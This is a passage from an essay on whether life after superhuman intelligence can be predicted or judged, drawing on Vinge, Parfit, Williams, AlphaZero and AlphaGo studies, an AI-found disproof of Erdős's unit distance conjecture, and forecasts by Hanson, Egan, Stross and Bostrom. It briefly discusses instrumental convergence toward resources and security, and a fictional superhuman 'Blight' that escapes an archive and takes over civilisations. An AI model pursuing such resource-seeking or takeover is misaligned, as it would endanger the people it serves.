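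For this to work, the superintelligence must keep its values. Bostrom argued that it would, and that it is a mistake to expect any sufficiently clever being to revolt and choose a worthier purpose. That seems right for a machine with a single clear purpose, since replacing the purpose would usually be a bad way to achieve it. It is less obvious for a mind with several vague and conflicting values, like a human's, because working out what it wants may be hard to separate from changing what it wants. The superintelligence must also have no serious rival. Bostrom suspected that many independent competing agents were unlikely, but if they did exist, the result might be a compromise that none of them had aimed at.

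The hypothesis also treats values as quantities to maximise. Although "as many park benches as possible" describes an end state, if an odd one, "democracy" doesn't, because a citizen who values democracy wants people to go on making decisions. No arrangement of matter contains the most democracy. Yampolskiy observes that the goal may also be as abstract as making the world better, and that any desirable state can be reached by infinitely many paths, most of them undesirable or unsafe. If a track takes ten thousand years to reach its end, hundreds of generations will live along the way, and we can infer very little about their lives from the attractor.

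Whatever an agent's final goals are, it will probably find energy, raw materials and security useful. AI theorists call this instrumental convergence, and it gives a forecaster something to predict even without knowing the agent's values. It also lets people recognise that something was designed without knowing its purpose. Explorers who found a huge alien machine full of superconducting cables could infer that its builders wanted to move electricity efficiently, even if they never discovered what the electricity was for.

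Yampolskiy goes much further, and too far, in claiming that all sufficiently intelligent agents will converge on the same instrumental goals, and that these reduce to a single drive to become the most intelligent agent possible. A machine whose only goal was to switch itself off would need no further intelligence, and one whose goal was to prove a single theorem could stop once it had done so. It is more plausible that most possible goals favour gathering resources, but builders don't pick goals at random. They might choose goals that require few resources, though they might also fail to give the machine those goals.

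Even if the weaker claim is true, it mainly predicts what agents will need, not what they will do with it. Venice and Sparta both needed food, water and protection from their enemies. A historian who knew only this could rule out some possibilities, such as a city with no farmland and no trade. She could not deduce that Venice would elect a doge and Sparta would have two kings, or which city she would prefer to live in.

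Both approaches let a forecaster predict more than Vinge thought possible. They work best for a future shaped by a single powerful agent with a simple goal, which Yudkowsky expects to be dull. For a society of many kinds of people with many aims, which might be a weirdtopia, a forecaster can predict little more than the energy supply.

### Inventing the wheel

Philosophers argued well before Vinge that the future is partly unpredictable, without mentioning superhuman minds. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict the future course of history by scientific methods. His reasons were that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that nobody can predict by such methods what people will know in future, because they would then know it already.

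Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated the point in *After Virtue* (1981) with two people in the Stone Age. One predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. To answer, the first has to describe a rim, a hub, spokes and an axle. By the time he finishes, he has invented the wheel himself, so nobody else can invent it later.

Popper and MacIntyre's argument has the same form as Vinge's Principle. If you can predict a chess move exactly, you can play it, and if you can predict an invention in full detail, you have already invented it. But the inventor of the wheel need not be cleverer than his neighbours, who can understand the wheel at a glance once he has made one. They could not predict it because they lacked the idea, whereas a person cannot predict Deep Blue's moves because they lack the ability. If Popper was right, people in every century have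 been unable to describe their future in full, and superhuman minds would make that problem worse.

Like Vinge's Principle, the argument rules out only detailed predictions. Dmitri Mendeleev left gaps in his periodic table for undiscovered elements and predicted several of their properties. A French chemist discovered one of them, gallium, in 1875. Mendeleev could do this because he already had the idea that connected the elements. H. G. Wells, by contrast, predicted roughly what an invention would do without being able to make it. His 1914 novel described bombs that drew their energy from atoms and could ruin a city, but he got the mechanism wrong, and his bombs go on exploding for days.

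Predicting when a discovery will come is also hard. On the morning of 19 September 1994, the mathematician Andrew Wiles was close to giving up on his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, though he knew as much about it as anyone, and then he saw how to complete it. His misjudgment doesn't make every estimate of timing worthless. If a bookmaker offered odds of 100 to 1 both for and against a commercial fusion power station by 2030, almost everyone would prefer one bet to the other.

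Popper's obstacle disappears once somebody has made the discovery and explained it. Vinge's comparison with goldfish implied that people would not understand superhuman ideas even after an explanation. Games provide some evidence on this, because programs have played them better than any human for years and people have tried hard to learn from the programs.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

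Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to find ideas in AlphaZero that human players lacked and teach them to some of the world's best players.

Researchers looked for patterns in AlphaZero's internal activity that were stronger when it followed its preferred line of play than when it considered worse ones. Many of these patterns were already familiar to humans or fitted only a single position, so the researchers filtered them. They kept a pattern only if an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples, which eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then compared the remaining patterns with those in grandmasters' games and in AlphaZero's own, and discarded 27.1% of them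 because they did not seem new.

The pupils were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each tried to solve a set of puzzles, saw AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted new puzzles based on the same ideas.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 (25%) to 24 out of 51 (47%). Of the 13 ideas tested, they improved on eight, stayed the same on three and did worse on two.

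In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero moved it two squares further, then retreated it to the grandmaster's square after Black attacked it with a pawn. The only difference was that the pawn had moved, which weakened Black's king enough for White to sacrifice its queen several moves later and come out ahead. If the pawn had stayed where it was, the same sacrifice would have lost the game.

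The study was small and had no control group, and it counted an answer as correct if it agreed with AlphaZero's. Schut and colleagues admit that some puzzles may have been harder than others, and that the grandmasters may just have learned to look for stranger moves. They also chose ideas that a weaker program could learn, so the results show that people can learn some of AlphaZero's ideas, not that they can learn most of them. The grandmasters could use the ideas, but the researchers struggled to put them into words, and they say it isn't immediately clear exactly what the puzzles for one idea have in common.

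### Go players after AlphaGo

In March 2016, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play its most famous move, the 37th of the second game. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* reports that Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, said after losing to a later version in 2017 that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go".

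Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo, a superhuman Go program, to estimate the player's chance of winning after each move and after the best available move. A move that left the chance three percentage points lower than the best move scored 97. The quality of play changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after superhuman Go programs appeared.

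Players also started to leave known sequences of moves earlier in the game. The researchers identified the first move in each game that produced a sequence not found in their records. Before 2016, these new moves were on average about 0.61 points worse than comparable moves. Afterwards the difference shrank to about 0.09, as ordinary moves improved by about 0.60 points and new ones by about 1.11.

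Memorising the programs' moves does not seem to explain all of the professionals' improvement. Shin and colleagues removed the roughly 40% of human moves that matched the program's choice, and the remaining moves still showed the improvement. So did moves 21 to 50, which players are unlikely to have memorised because 99% of games are historically new by move 21.

The timing alone doesn't prove that AI caused the change, but *Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment that provides better evidence. Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to the new programs, did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did.

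People have therefore learned from superhuman players without catching up with them. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* rates AlphaGo Zero, a successor of AlphaGo, at 5,185 and reports that no human has exceeded 3,900. By the Elo formula, a player rated 3,900 would win about one game in 1,600 against it. This fits Hanson's view that people can follow an explanation of something they could never have predicted. But Go and chess have fixed rules, and a player who doubts a strange move can test it by playing on. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* calls games a rare example of machines' strategies changing how people solve problems.

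### A proof nobody expected

A recent case comes from mathematics. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a row give *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2*n*. A carefully scaled grid gives slightly more. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, meaning that for any fixed δ above zero, the maximum number of pairs would stay below *n*<sup>1+δ</sup> once *n* was large enough.

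In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its general-purpose models had disproved the conjecture. The points of Erdős's grid correspond to numbers of the form *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. The model replaced these numbers with a series of increasingly complicated number systems, which contain many more numbers exactly one unit from zero. Adding any of those numbers to a point gives another point one unit away, so a suitable patch of points has many pairs that are one unit apart.

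Alon, Bloom and seven colleagues checked the argument and published a simpler version in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026). They write that perhaps most experts had believed the conjecture. Will Sawin, one of the nine, saw that a single prime number could replace the many primes the model had used, and the group calls that part of the original argument "unnecessarily subtle". Sawin also showed that δ can be about 0.014. In *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* (2026), Senger treats the disproof as established but notes that the best known upper limit is still *n*<sup>4/3</sup>, so the exact answer remains open.

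In *Beyond the Library*, Soltani Moakhar, Gholami and colleagues (2026) used an AI system to translate the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Their version assumes some well-known earlier theorems. Lean can confirm that the conclusion follows, but people still have to judge whether the formal statement matches what Erdős meant.

Specialists recognised the proof's ingredients, some of them decades old, and improved on it once they had seen it, so it was unlike an air conditioner in the eleventh century. Solving one problem also doesn't make the model superhuman at mathematics in general. But the case shows a limit to predicting results from goals. OpenAI was testing whether its models could solve open problems, and anyone confident of success could have predicted that the answer would be correct. Most experts would then have wrongly expected a proof of the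 conjecture.

A chess spectator knows what success will look like, because the goal is checkmate. In mathematics, the goal is to find the right answer, whatever it turns out to be. A superhuman mind that wanted to create a good society would be in the mathematician's position. People who knew its aim and trusted its ability could be confident that the society would be good, yet picture it as wrongly as the experts pictured Erdős's points. The experts had a proof they could check line by line, but people who found the new society appalling would have to decide without one whether to revise their idea of a good society or their trust in the mind that built it.

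## Whether good and bad apply to minds that copy and merge

People appalled by a superhuman mind's society might decide that the society was bad, or that they had been wrong about what is good. At the end of his 1993 paper, Vinge raised a third possibility, that neither "good" nor "bad" would apply. He thought the new era would be "too different to fit into the classical frame of good and evil", however cleverly and kindly people brought it about.

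His reason is that this frame assumes isolated minds that never change and that communicate through narrow channels such as speech. Ordinary morality relies on these assumptions. We can blame a thief only if we can tell him apart from his neighbours and he is still the same person who stole. We ask people for promises partly because we can't read their thoughts. Vinge expected strongly superhuman minds to copy, merge and share thoughts at high speed, so they don't fit that frame. He noticed that such a world looks wonderful in one way, since its inhabitants could truly know one another, but also resembles his worst case, in which minds like ours survive mainly as components of larger ones.

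### A mind that lives forever

Vinge leads up to this claim with a dilemma about immortality: a mind that lives forever either ends up repeating itself like a tape loop or grows until it loses its fellow feeling for the person it once was. The later mind would still be everything the original was, and vastly more, so he doesn't call such growth death. He compares it to new life growing gradually out of old.

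By a tape loop, Vinge must mean that the later centuries would be much like the earlier ones, not that they would repeat exactly. A memory of only 1,000 bits has 2<sup>1000</sup> possible states, or about 10<sup>301</sup>, while three thousand years contain about 10<sup>11</sup> seconds. The similarity may not bother everyone, since a woman who forgets most of what she reads can enjoy the same novel every forty years.

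Growth is harder to dismiss. In "Personal Identity" (1971), the British philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a similar case, in which beings have everlasting bodies but memories and intentions that extend over only limited periods. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he distinguished connectedness from continuity. Two stages of a life are connected if the later stage directly inherits memories, intentions or character from the earlier one, and connectedness comes in degrees. They are continuous if a chain of overlapping strong connections joins them. A woman of ninety may have few direct connections with the child she was at four but still be continuous with her.

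Vinge's growing mind is better off than Parfit's everlasting beings because it keeps its early memories, even as they become a smaller share of the whole. Adults have also outgrown their childhood selves, and most still feel some tenderness for the child they were. Vinge is right that the mind might lose all fellow feeling for its original self, but growth alone doesn't cause that loss.

Even where it does happen, moral questions remain. Parfit describes a young Russian nobleman of the nineteenth century who will inherit estates and intends to give the land to the peasants. He knows that his ideals may fade, so he signs a document giving the land away, which only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise not to revoke it even if he asks her to, and says that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. In middle age, he asks her to revoke it. She may feel that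 only the young man could release her from her promise, and that he no longer exists. She still faces a moral question, though it is painful and may have no clean solution.

Copying could let such people consult their earlier selves, which the nobleman couldn't do. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, suggest that a saved earlier state of a digital mind could examine later changes to that mind and approve or veto them. A saved copy of the young nobleman could then judge how he had changed. His verdict wouldn't settle whether the changes were good, though, since an earlier self could be as shocked by a real improvement as Franklin might be by the modern world.

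### Division and the vote

Parfit's best-known case has surgeons transplant each half of a man's brain into a different body. Both patients wake with his memories and character. If only one operation had succeeded, we would say that he had survived, so it would be odd to say that the second success killed him. But the two patients are different people, so they can't both be him, and nothing favours one over the other. Parfit concluded that the man is neither of them, and that this matters much less than it seems, because his relation to each patient contains everything that makes ordinary survival worth wanting.

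If that is right, "Is this the same person?" can be a poor guide to what we care about. Many rules still depend on the answer, including voting rules. Suppose 400 voters support a measure and 600 oppose it. On the morning of the vote, one supporter makes 201 copies of herself, and the measure passes by 601 to 600. If each copy is a person, everyone has obeyed the rule "one person, one vote". *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) leaves open whether an exact copy is a new person or the same person running twice.

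They propose that someone who makes copies might have to share her voting power with them. Each of the 202 identical minds would then have 1/202 of a vote, and the measure would fail by 600 to 400. This seems fair on the morning of the election. But twenty years later, one copy may be a farmer and another a judge, with different friends and opinions, and still giving each of them 1/202 of a vote would leave them almost powerless.

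How many votes copies should have depends on what votes are for. A forum discussion, *Ideas wanted democracy in an em world* (an "em" is an emulated mind), considers the ideas that equal votes are fair and that elections align rulers' interests with those of the people they rule. One participant doubts both, but if either is correct, a copy with her own life to lead has a good claim to a full vote. Elections also pool judgements. If 101 people decide independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time, but only 60% of the time if the voters are fresh copies who all think alike. If votes are for pooling judgements, copies should gain them as they begin to think for themselves.

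Ordinary parents also add voters, but slowly, and their children often vote against them. Shulman and Bostrom point out that if people could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, societies would probably restrict reproduction. They conclude that once anyone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, a democracy must either change the voting rule or regulate the making of minds.

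Vinge's reason therefore holds for the voting rule but not for the judgement of fairness behind it. The 601 to 600 result looks like cheating because we know roughly what an election is supposed to do. If fairness had stopped applying to minds that copy themselves, nobody would have grounds to object to the result or to prefer one fix to another.

### Promises and guilt after a merger

Merging causes a different problem. Suppose Ada has promised her brother never to reveal where he is hiding, and Bea has promised a court to reveal everything she learns about him. They merge, and the resulting mind remembers making both promises. It can't keep both, but neither could an unmerged person who had made incompatible promises. Companies face a version of this problem when they merge, and the new company normally takes on the debts and contracts of both. After Ada and Bea merge, the brother and the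 court still exist, and each can still say what they are owed.

Guilt is more difficult. Suppose instead that Ada had secretly committed a murder and Bea was innocent. If a judge imprisons the merged mind, the punishment also affects the memories and hopes that came from Bea. If the judge releases it, murderers will have a reason to merge. Parfit thought that a weaker connection with the criminal might reduce the punishment someone deserves. His example is a ninety-year-old winner of the Nobel Peace Prize who confesses to injuring a policeman in a drunken fight when he was twenty. A judge could likewise reduce the merged mind's sentence, but even half a sentence would punish everything that came from Bea.

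Bostrom and Shulman suggest that closely related copies may share responsibility, much as we hold a person responsible for what she did years ago. They also expect that threats of personal punishment won't deter minds willing to sacrifice themselves for a group, so governments might have to direct penalties at the group's goals or at whoever made the minds. Such penalties could prevent crimes and compensate victims, but they leave open what the merged mind deserves, and Vinge's claim is strongest on that question.

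Vinge suggested that people might one day distinguish self from others by the speed of the connection between them. This partly fits how we count people now. Around 200 million nerve fibres join the two halves of a human brain, and we count the halves as one person, whereas we count two people talking as two. The rule might describe what a self is at a given moment, but a court would also need to know who had been connected to whom, and when, because a murderer could become part of somebody else before a trial and separate again afterwards.

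### Suffering, consent and deprivation

Much of morality doesn't depend on counting persons. A mind's agony is bad whether that mind is one person, a fifth of a person or a temporary union of six. Bostrom and Shulman hold that running the same conscious program twice produces twice as much experience, so copying a suffering mind makes matters worse even if we can't say whether the copy is someone new. They also argue that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came to exist. The main objection to Vinge is that many moral judgments about experiences still hold, even though his argument may defeat rules about persons.

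Consent is a less reliable safeguard when minds can copy themselves. It normally protects people because they can refuse, and most will refuse a bad enough offer. But a single unusually compliant mind could copy itself a million times to meet demand for cheap labour, and every copy would sincerely agree to the work. Bostrom and Shulman say that informed consent isn't a reliable enough safeguard in such a case, or when a mind's makers designed it to consent. They advise against making a mind that is likely to be miserable, even if it would approve of its own creation. Consent still matters, but anyone judging such a society would need to ask why the minds agreed.

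Deprivation is harder to judge than suffering because it depends partly on who survives. Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure might lead owners to erase digital minds frequently and replace them with better ones. An erased mind might be mature but only a few hours old, and able to live for centuries. If it was a separate person, it lost almost its whole life. But suppose a woman copies herself at nine to get more work done, and the copy agrees to be deleted at five. Parfit's view suggests this may be closer to forgetting a workday than to dying. Much depends on whether the copy learned or decided anything that the original will never know.

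A forum post, *Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"*, criticizes this whole approach as too human. It compares the propositions to an updated Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and argues that the Declaration's underlying categories won't survive an intelligence explosion and probably never described our own world properly either. This last point weakens the objection, because if people could condemn slavery and torture with a faulty idea of what a person is, a better idea might improve their moral judgements rather than make such judgements impossible.

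### Good's Meta-Golden Rule

Vinge expected some ethics to apply. He wrote that much of what we value, including knowledge, memory and thought, need never be lost. He also saw "glimmerings" of an ethics for the new era in the Meta-Golden Rule, which he credited to I. J. Good. The rule is to treat your inferiors as you would want your superiors to treat you. Vinge remembered hearing of it in the 1960s but couldn't find where Good had stated it, and he left the rule out of the version of his essay published in *Whole Earth Review*.

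Following the ordinary golden rule can benefit you, because people you treat well may treat you well in return. Vinge admitted that the benefit of following Good's rule is hard to describe, and that most of his friends didn't believe in the rule. A farmer's kindness to his pigs doesn't protect him from a superhuman mind, which can do what it likes with him regardless. Vinge had the more modest hope that if humans managed to follow the rule, that might be some evidence of how plausible such kindness is in this universe.

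The rule suits minds that merge because it compares the strong with the weak and doesn't require anyone to count persons. It does require some idea of what is good for the weaker party. For example, a man who would like a superior mind to teach him geometry shouldn't try to teach geometry to his dog. His underlying wish is for the superior mind to find out what is good for him and care about it, and he can do that for the dog.

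### The relativism of distance

The British philosopher Bernard Williams sometimes withheld judgement for a different reason, based on a view he called the relativism of distance. According to *A Humanistic Discipline* (2020), a lecture on his work, the argument dates from a 1974 paper and hardly changed over the next three decades.

For Williams, another way of life is a real option for us if we could live that way in our actual circumstances without deceiving ourselves or losing touch with reality, and if we could defend the change by rationally comparing the two lives. The life of a medieval samurai fails this test. A man in modern Osaka can buy a sword, but he has no feudal lord to serve. Williams argued that when a way of life isn't a real option, praising or blaming it serves no purpose, though we can still say that the samurai's code was wrong. This doesn't mean that every society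 is right by its own standards. Callcut emphasises in *Wrestling with relativism*, an essay on Williams, that culture and history can influence our ethics without making everyone right.

A society of merging minds seems at least as distant from us as medieval Japan. Nobody alive can join one, and someone who now claimed to live as part of a shared mind would be deceiving himself. If Williams's test applies to such a society, we should stop calling it good or bad, and Vinge's conclusion would follow without his argument about isolated minds.

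But in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Williams restricted his relativism of distance to history. He denied that it covered foreign societies today, since people living now have to deal with one another. A future that we are helping to bring about is closer to that case than to the samurai's, so the relativism of distance fits someone building that future less well than someone who only contemplates it. We can't alter medieval Japan, but a parliament deciding whether to permit merging will make minds that merge more or less likely, and its members can't avoid asking whether permission would be better than refusal.

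Williams's relativism may still fit a remote enough future. People could move towards merged minds by small steps, each a real option for those who take it, and arrive after a thousand years at a life that was never a real option for us. Other people would make most of the decisions along the way. Even then, Williams allowed that justice might be an exception to his relativism. Some samurai, for example, are said to have tested new swords on passers-by. We may see little point in blaming a samurai who lived by a code we can't share, but we can still recognise that the passer-by was wronged.

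### Neither good nor bad

A third kind of society would be neither good nor bad, even after people had learned everything relevant about it. Vinge's reason doesn't show that any society would be like this, because suffering, and much of consent and fairness, would still apply. It does show that some questions may have no answer for us to discover. Suppose that a thousand minds freely merge into one, and nobody suffers. Did 999 people die? On Parfit's view, once we know what became of their memories, characters and plans, there is no further fact about who survived. We would have to decide how much the loss of separate lives matters.

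People would disagree about the merger, as they do about a universe of pure pleasure. Someone who values variety might call it a disaster, while someone who thinks loneliness is the worst part of human life might call it a blessing. They would be disagreeing about whether it was good, so both would be using the word. People who disagree in this way could still agree on policy. Shulman and Bostrom consider giving 0.01% of all resources to humans and the rest to digital minds that get far more wellbeing from each unit. Someone who cares only about total wellbeing would find this about 99.99% as good as giving the digital minds everything. They guess that an ordinary human might find it at least 90% as good as humans having everything, since digital minds could make the world so rich that a tiny share would be a fortune.

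The thousand merged minds are therefore best described as a society we don't yet know how to judge, and parts of the judgement may depend on what we decide rather than on facts we could discover. Other parts are easy. For example, if half of the thousand had merged only because the others threatened to delete them, we would know that something had gone wrong even before working out how many people were left.

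## Attempts to describe life after superhuman intelligence

Vinge wrote fiction for decades about a period that he thought nobody could describe, and he found several ways around Campbell's objection. Others have since tried to describe it, usually assuming that something familiar survives, such as human minds, the laws of economics or the things people enjoy.

### Vinge's ways round the problem

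In *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), nearly everyone vanishes from Earth during the twenty-third century. The survivors missed it because they were inside "bobbles", spheres in which time stops for a set period. When they come out, they disagree about what happened. Some suspect an alien attack, while others think humanity became something greater that nobody left behind is clever enough to understand.

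The survivors left at different dates, and those who left later have more powerful technology. People from the late twenty-first century have only the tools of their time. Those who left shortly before the disappearance can live indefinitely, control their machines by thought, and each own more weapons than a twentieth-century country. Vinge could work out this technology by extending trends, and he stopped just short of the disappearance itself. The novel's detective solves a murder, but nobody finds out what caused the disappearance. One traveller who has explored the galaxy for thousands of years found two other civilisations that vanished in a similar way, but no proof of the cause.

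In *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), Vinge changed the laws of physics instead. The galaxy has four zones, and minds can be more powerful the further they are from its centre. Earth is in the Slow Zone, where people can think but machines can't and nothing travels faster than light. Further out, in the Beyond, many species trade and spread rumours over a shared network. Superhuman "Powers" live in the outermost zone and do things nobody in the Beyond understands. In 2003 Vinge told the interviewer Jayme Lynn Blaschke that the zones were "a very tunable restriction on progress". In *Vernor Vinge Norwescon 33 Interview* (McCauley, 2009), he said they were "just a fiction to make these stories possible".

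One Power, the Blight, escapes from an ancient archive, takes over whole civilisations and pursues a ship carrying the one thing able to stop it. Readers can follow this because the Blight wants territory and safety, which would help an agent with almost any goal, but they never learn what it would do with a galaxy. Another Power rebuilds a man so that it can deal with humans through him. Intermediaries are common in such stories, and the SF Encyclopedia calls it a useful approach to give the stories a central character who is untypical of the time but with whom today's readers can empathise.

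Vinge described one kind of unfamiliar mind in detail. The Tines are dog-like animals that live in packs. Each pack is a single person, whose character can change when a member dies or a new one joins. So Vinge could imagine minds with shifting boundaries, provided they were about as intelligent as humans.

He set the prequel, *A Deepness in the Sky* (1999), in the Slow Zone. *A Finite Future* (2011), an essay on the novel, notes that it is unusual for technological progress in a space opera to turn out to be finite. Vinge explained in his 1998 replies that progress in the Slow Zone levels off after a few hundred years, and that people there remember our time as the "era of failed dreams". To write about the far future in his usual detail, he had to assume that his own forecast was wrong.

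### Bacteria and corporations

Vinge came closest to describing this life directly in *Nature, Bloody in Tooth and Claw?* (1996), a short essay that he wrote for a science-fiction convention and later attached to his 1998 replies. Many people feared that superhuman machines would treat humans as humans treat animals. Vinge offered two other models, bacteria and business corporations.

Bacteria compete and eat one another, but they also pass genes to very different types of bacteria, so a useful trait can outlive the ones that first had it. Vinge compared bacteria to a library holding four billion years of solutions. Corporations compete mainly through knowledge, which can survive a bankruptcy, and they grow, shrink, merge and split.

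Vinge combined the two into a worldwide network with billions of nodes, many of them superhuman. As in his 1993 paper, selves would grow and shrink to suit their work, and the speed of their connections would determine where one ended and another began. A very large mind might break up into "smaller souls", perhaps of human size, for work that involved moving around. Competition would be more like sharing, and the losers would continue to take part. He found this world frightening because it undermines the idea of a lasting self, but he thought it need not be cruel.

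Vinge's account is least convincing where it is reassuring. His two models, bacteria and companies, make it plausible that knowledge would survive competition between superhuman minds, but they give much less reason to think that the minds would. When one bacterium eats another, the victim gains nothing from the survival of its genes. The staff of a bankrupt company often do quite well, but they have lives outside it, and the law prevents its rivals from killing them. A defeated mind might be like the company rather than its staff, and disappear while others used what it knew.

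### A novel from the other side

The Australian writer Greg Egan set *Diaspora* (1997) well past the point where Vinge usually stopped. It opens in 2975 in Konishi polis, a society of conscious software, where a very old program creates new citizens. Egan told Farr (1997), in *Piffle interview*, that most of human civilisation has moved inside computers by then, though some conscious software inhabits robots and a few people still have ordinary bodies. A violent astronomical event devastates the people with bodies. The survivors make a very long journey to understand what happened and to find somewhere safe.

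Egan wanted to show this world through someone who finds it normal, and to make having a body seem strange and limiting. He told another interviewer, Marisa O'Keeffe, that the more he had succeeded, the more the book might put off some readers, and that he saw no honest way to avoid this. He argued that people who could reshape themselves as they liked would not spend centuries imitating us, and that much of what is central to our lives would therefore vanish or look very different.

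Konishi's citizens don't need food, land or wages, so economics hardly comes into the story. Egan kept curiosity, and his characters study mathematics and physics with the same pleasure as an enthusiastic scientist today, so a reader can follow them for a thousand years. But he too left out the most advanced minds. The citizens follow the trail of a far older species through a vast number of universes and never meet any of its members.

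*Accelerando* (2005), by the British writer Charles Stross, covers the transition itself. The SF Encyclopedia's entry on Stross calls it the fullest attempt yet in science fiction to show how a Singularity affects human life. The novel follows three generations of one family through the twenty-first century, while humanity's successors take planets apart to build computers and run an economy in which humans can't compete. According to a review on Fourmilab, events become so weird that even massively augmented humans perceive them "only dimly from a distance".

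Readers can disagree about how well the future in Stross's novel turns out. A forum post, *Accelerando as a “Slow, Reasonably Nice Takeoff” Story*, recommends the novel to people who expect defensive technology and a balance of power to keep something like a regular economy running. Stross has written that horrible things happen in the background, where most of humanity is wiped out and then brought back in mutilated form. The novel mostly follows the family, which survives.

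### The Age of Em

Hanson, who had objected to Vinge's word "unknowable", later wrote a book to show what people could work out if they tried. *The Age of Em* (2016) assumes that within about a century, engineers will learn to scan a human brain in fine detail and run it as software, before anyone builds human-level AI in another way. Such an emulation, or em, remembers being the scanned person and has the same skills and feelings.

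Hanson then applies standard economics, along with some physics and what social scientists know about people. He assumes that engineers can make only small changes to the minds they copy. Most of his analysis depends on this assumption, because it lets him apply evidence about human beings to the copies.

Hanson derives wages from supply and demand. Suppose, to use invented figures, that an em lawyer costs $2 an hour to run and clients pay $100. Running one more copy makes a profit of $98 an hour, so people would keep adding copies until the price fell close to $2. Human wages don't collapse like this because a new lawyer takes about 25 years to raise and train. Hanson therefore expects most ems to earn barely more than the cost of their hardware, energy and cooling, and to work for most of their waking hours. Employers would want copies of the best workers, so he expects the great majority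 of ems to descend from fewer than a thousand people. Despite their poverty, ems could live in virtual mansions, which cost almost nothing, and need never be hungry or ill.

A government might try to protect wages by limiting copies, but it would have to stop every other government from allowing them. Hanson estimates that the world economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people were foragers, every thousand years when they were farmers, and every fifteen years in the industrial era. He guesses that an em economy might double every month or so. If a city's economy doubled every month, it would be 4,096 times its original size after a year, while the economy of a city that had banned copying might not have grown at all.

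The speed of ems also follows from costs. Running a mind twice as fast takes roughly twice as much hardware, up to some limit, so a job costs about the same either way but the fast worker finishes sooner. Hanson guesses that a typical em would run about a thousand times faster than a human. A person takes about a tenth of a second to react, so such an em would take about a ten-thousandth of a second, in which light travels only 30 kilometres. Ems who wanted to talk without noticing a delay would therefore have to live close together, and Hanson expects them to crowd into a few very dense, hot cities. A robot body quick enough to suit a fast em would be about two millimetres tall.

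Hanson derives the ems' social life in the same way. Copies of one person would trust each other more than they trust anyone else, so he expects these "clans" to take over much of what families and firms do now. An em with a busy day could make short-lived copies called "spurs", which each do a few hours' work and then end or retire to a much slower speed. Since the spurs' memories don't return to the original, an em could remember a life of mostly leisure even if its copies spent most of their time working. Hanson also thinks that prosperity has made people more tolerant and self-indulgent, and that ems, being poor, might return to something like the values of farming societies, with more religion, hierarchy and self-discipline. Ordinary humans could live well on their investments if they had any, but could not earn a living by working.

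Hanson wants readers to understand this world before judging whether it would be good. He points out that our ancestors would also dislike much about our lives. He is cautiously favourable himself, because he expects there to be an enormous number of ems and most of them to find their lives worth living. But employers would have chosen ems partly for their willingness to live this way, so their contentment would be weaker evidence that their lives are good than it seems. The spurs are an even bigger problem, because nobody would be left to remember what their work was like.

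Bryan Caplan, an economist and a colleague of Hanson's, argued that owners would select the most docile minds and that the result would be slavery. He also doubted that ems would feel anything. If he is right about that, Hanson loses his reason for thinking the world good, though his wage forecasts could still be correct. The blogger Scott Alexander objected that the book wasn't weird enough. He thought that people who could run a brain would soon learn to change it, and that competition would reward them for removing whatever didn't help it work. This seems the more serious objection to the forecasts, because Hanson could not have used most of his evidence without assuming that ems stay human.

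Software not copied from a brain has also advanced much faster than Hanson expected. He had asked AI researchers how far their fields had moved towards human ability in the previous twenty years. They typically answered 5 to 10%, and he calculated from this that the rest would take two to four centuries. Brain emulation has barely begun. In 2024 scientists published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, while a human brain has about 86 billion.

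Even if emulation came first, *The Age of Em* would test only part of Vinge's claim. Ems are weakly superhuman in Vinge's sense, since they think fast but have minds like ours. Hanson expects their era to last only a year or two in ordinary time, though that would feel like a thousand years or more to a typical em. He says little about what would come next.

### When every practical problem is solved

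Hanson's ems have almost no free time, whereas the people Bostrom considered in *Deep Utopia* (2024) have nothing but free time. The book consists mainly of lectures that a fictional Bostrom gives over a week. Bostrom assumes that technology has become about as good as it can be and that society has solved its political problems. He makes these assumptions to ask what people would do with their lives if nothing needed doing, and doesn't predict that they will come true.

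Bostrom calls the loss of paid work shallow redundancy. People without jobs can still go to the gym, learn Spanish and bring up children. In deep redundancy, they could still do these things, but the activities would lose their usual point, because a pill would make them just as fit, a device could give them perfect Spanish and a robot would be a better parent.

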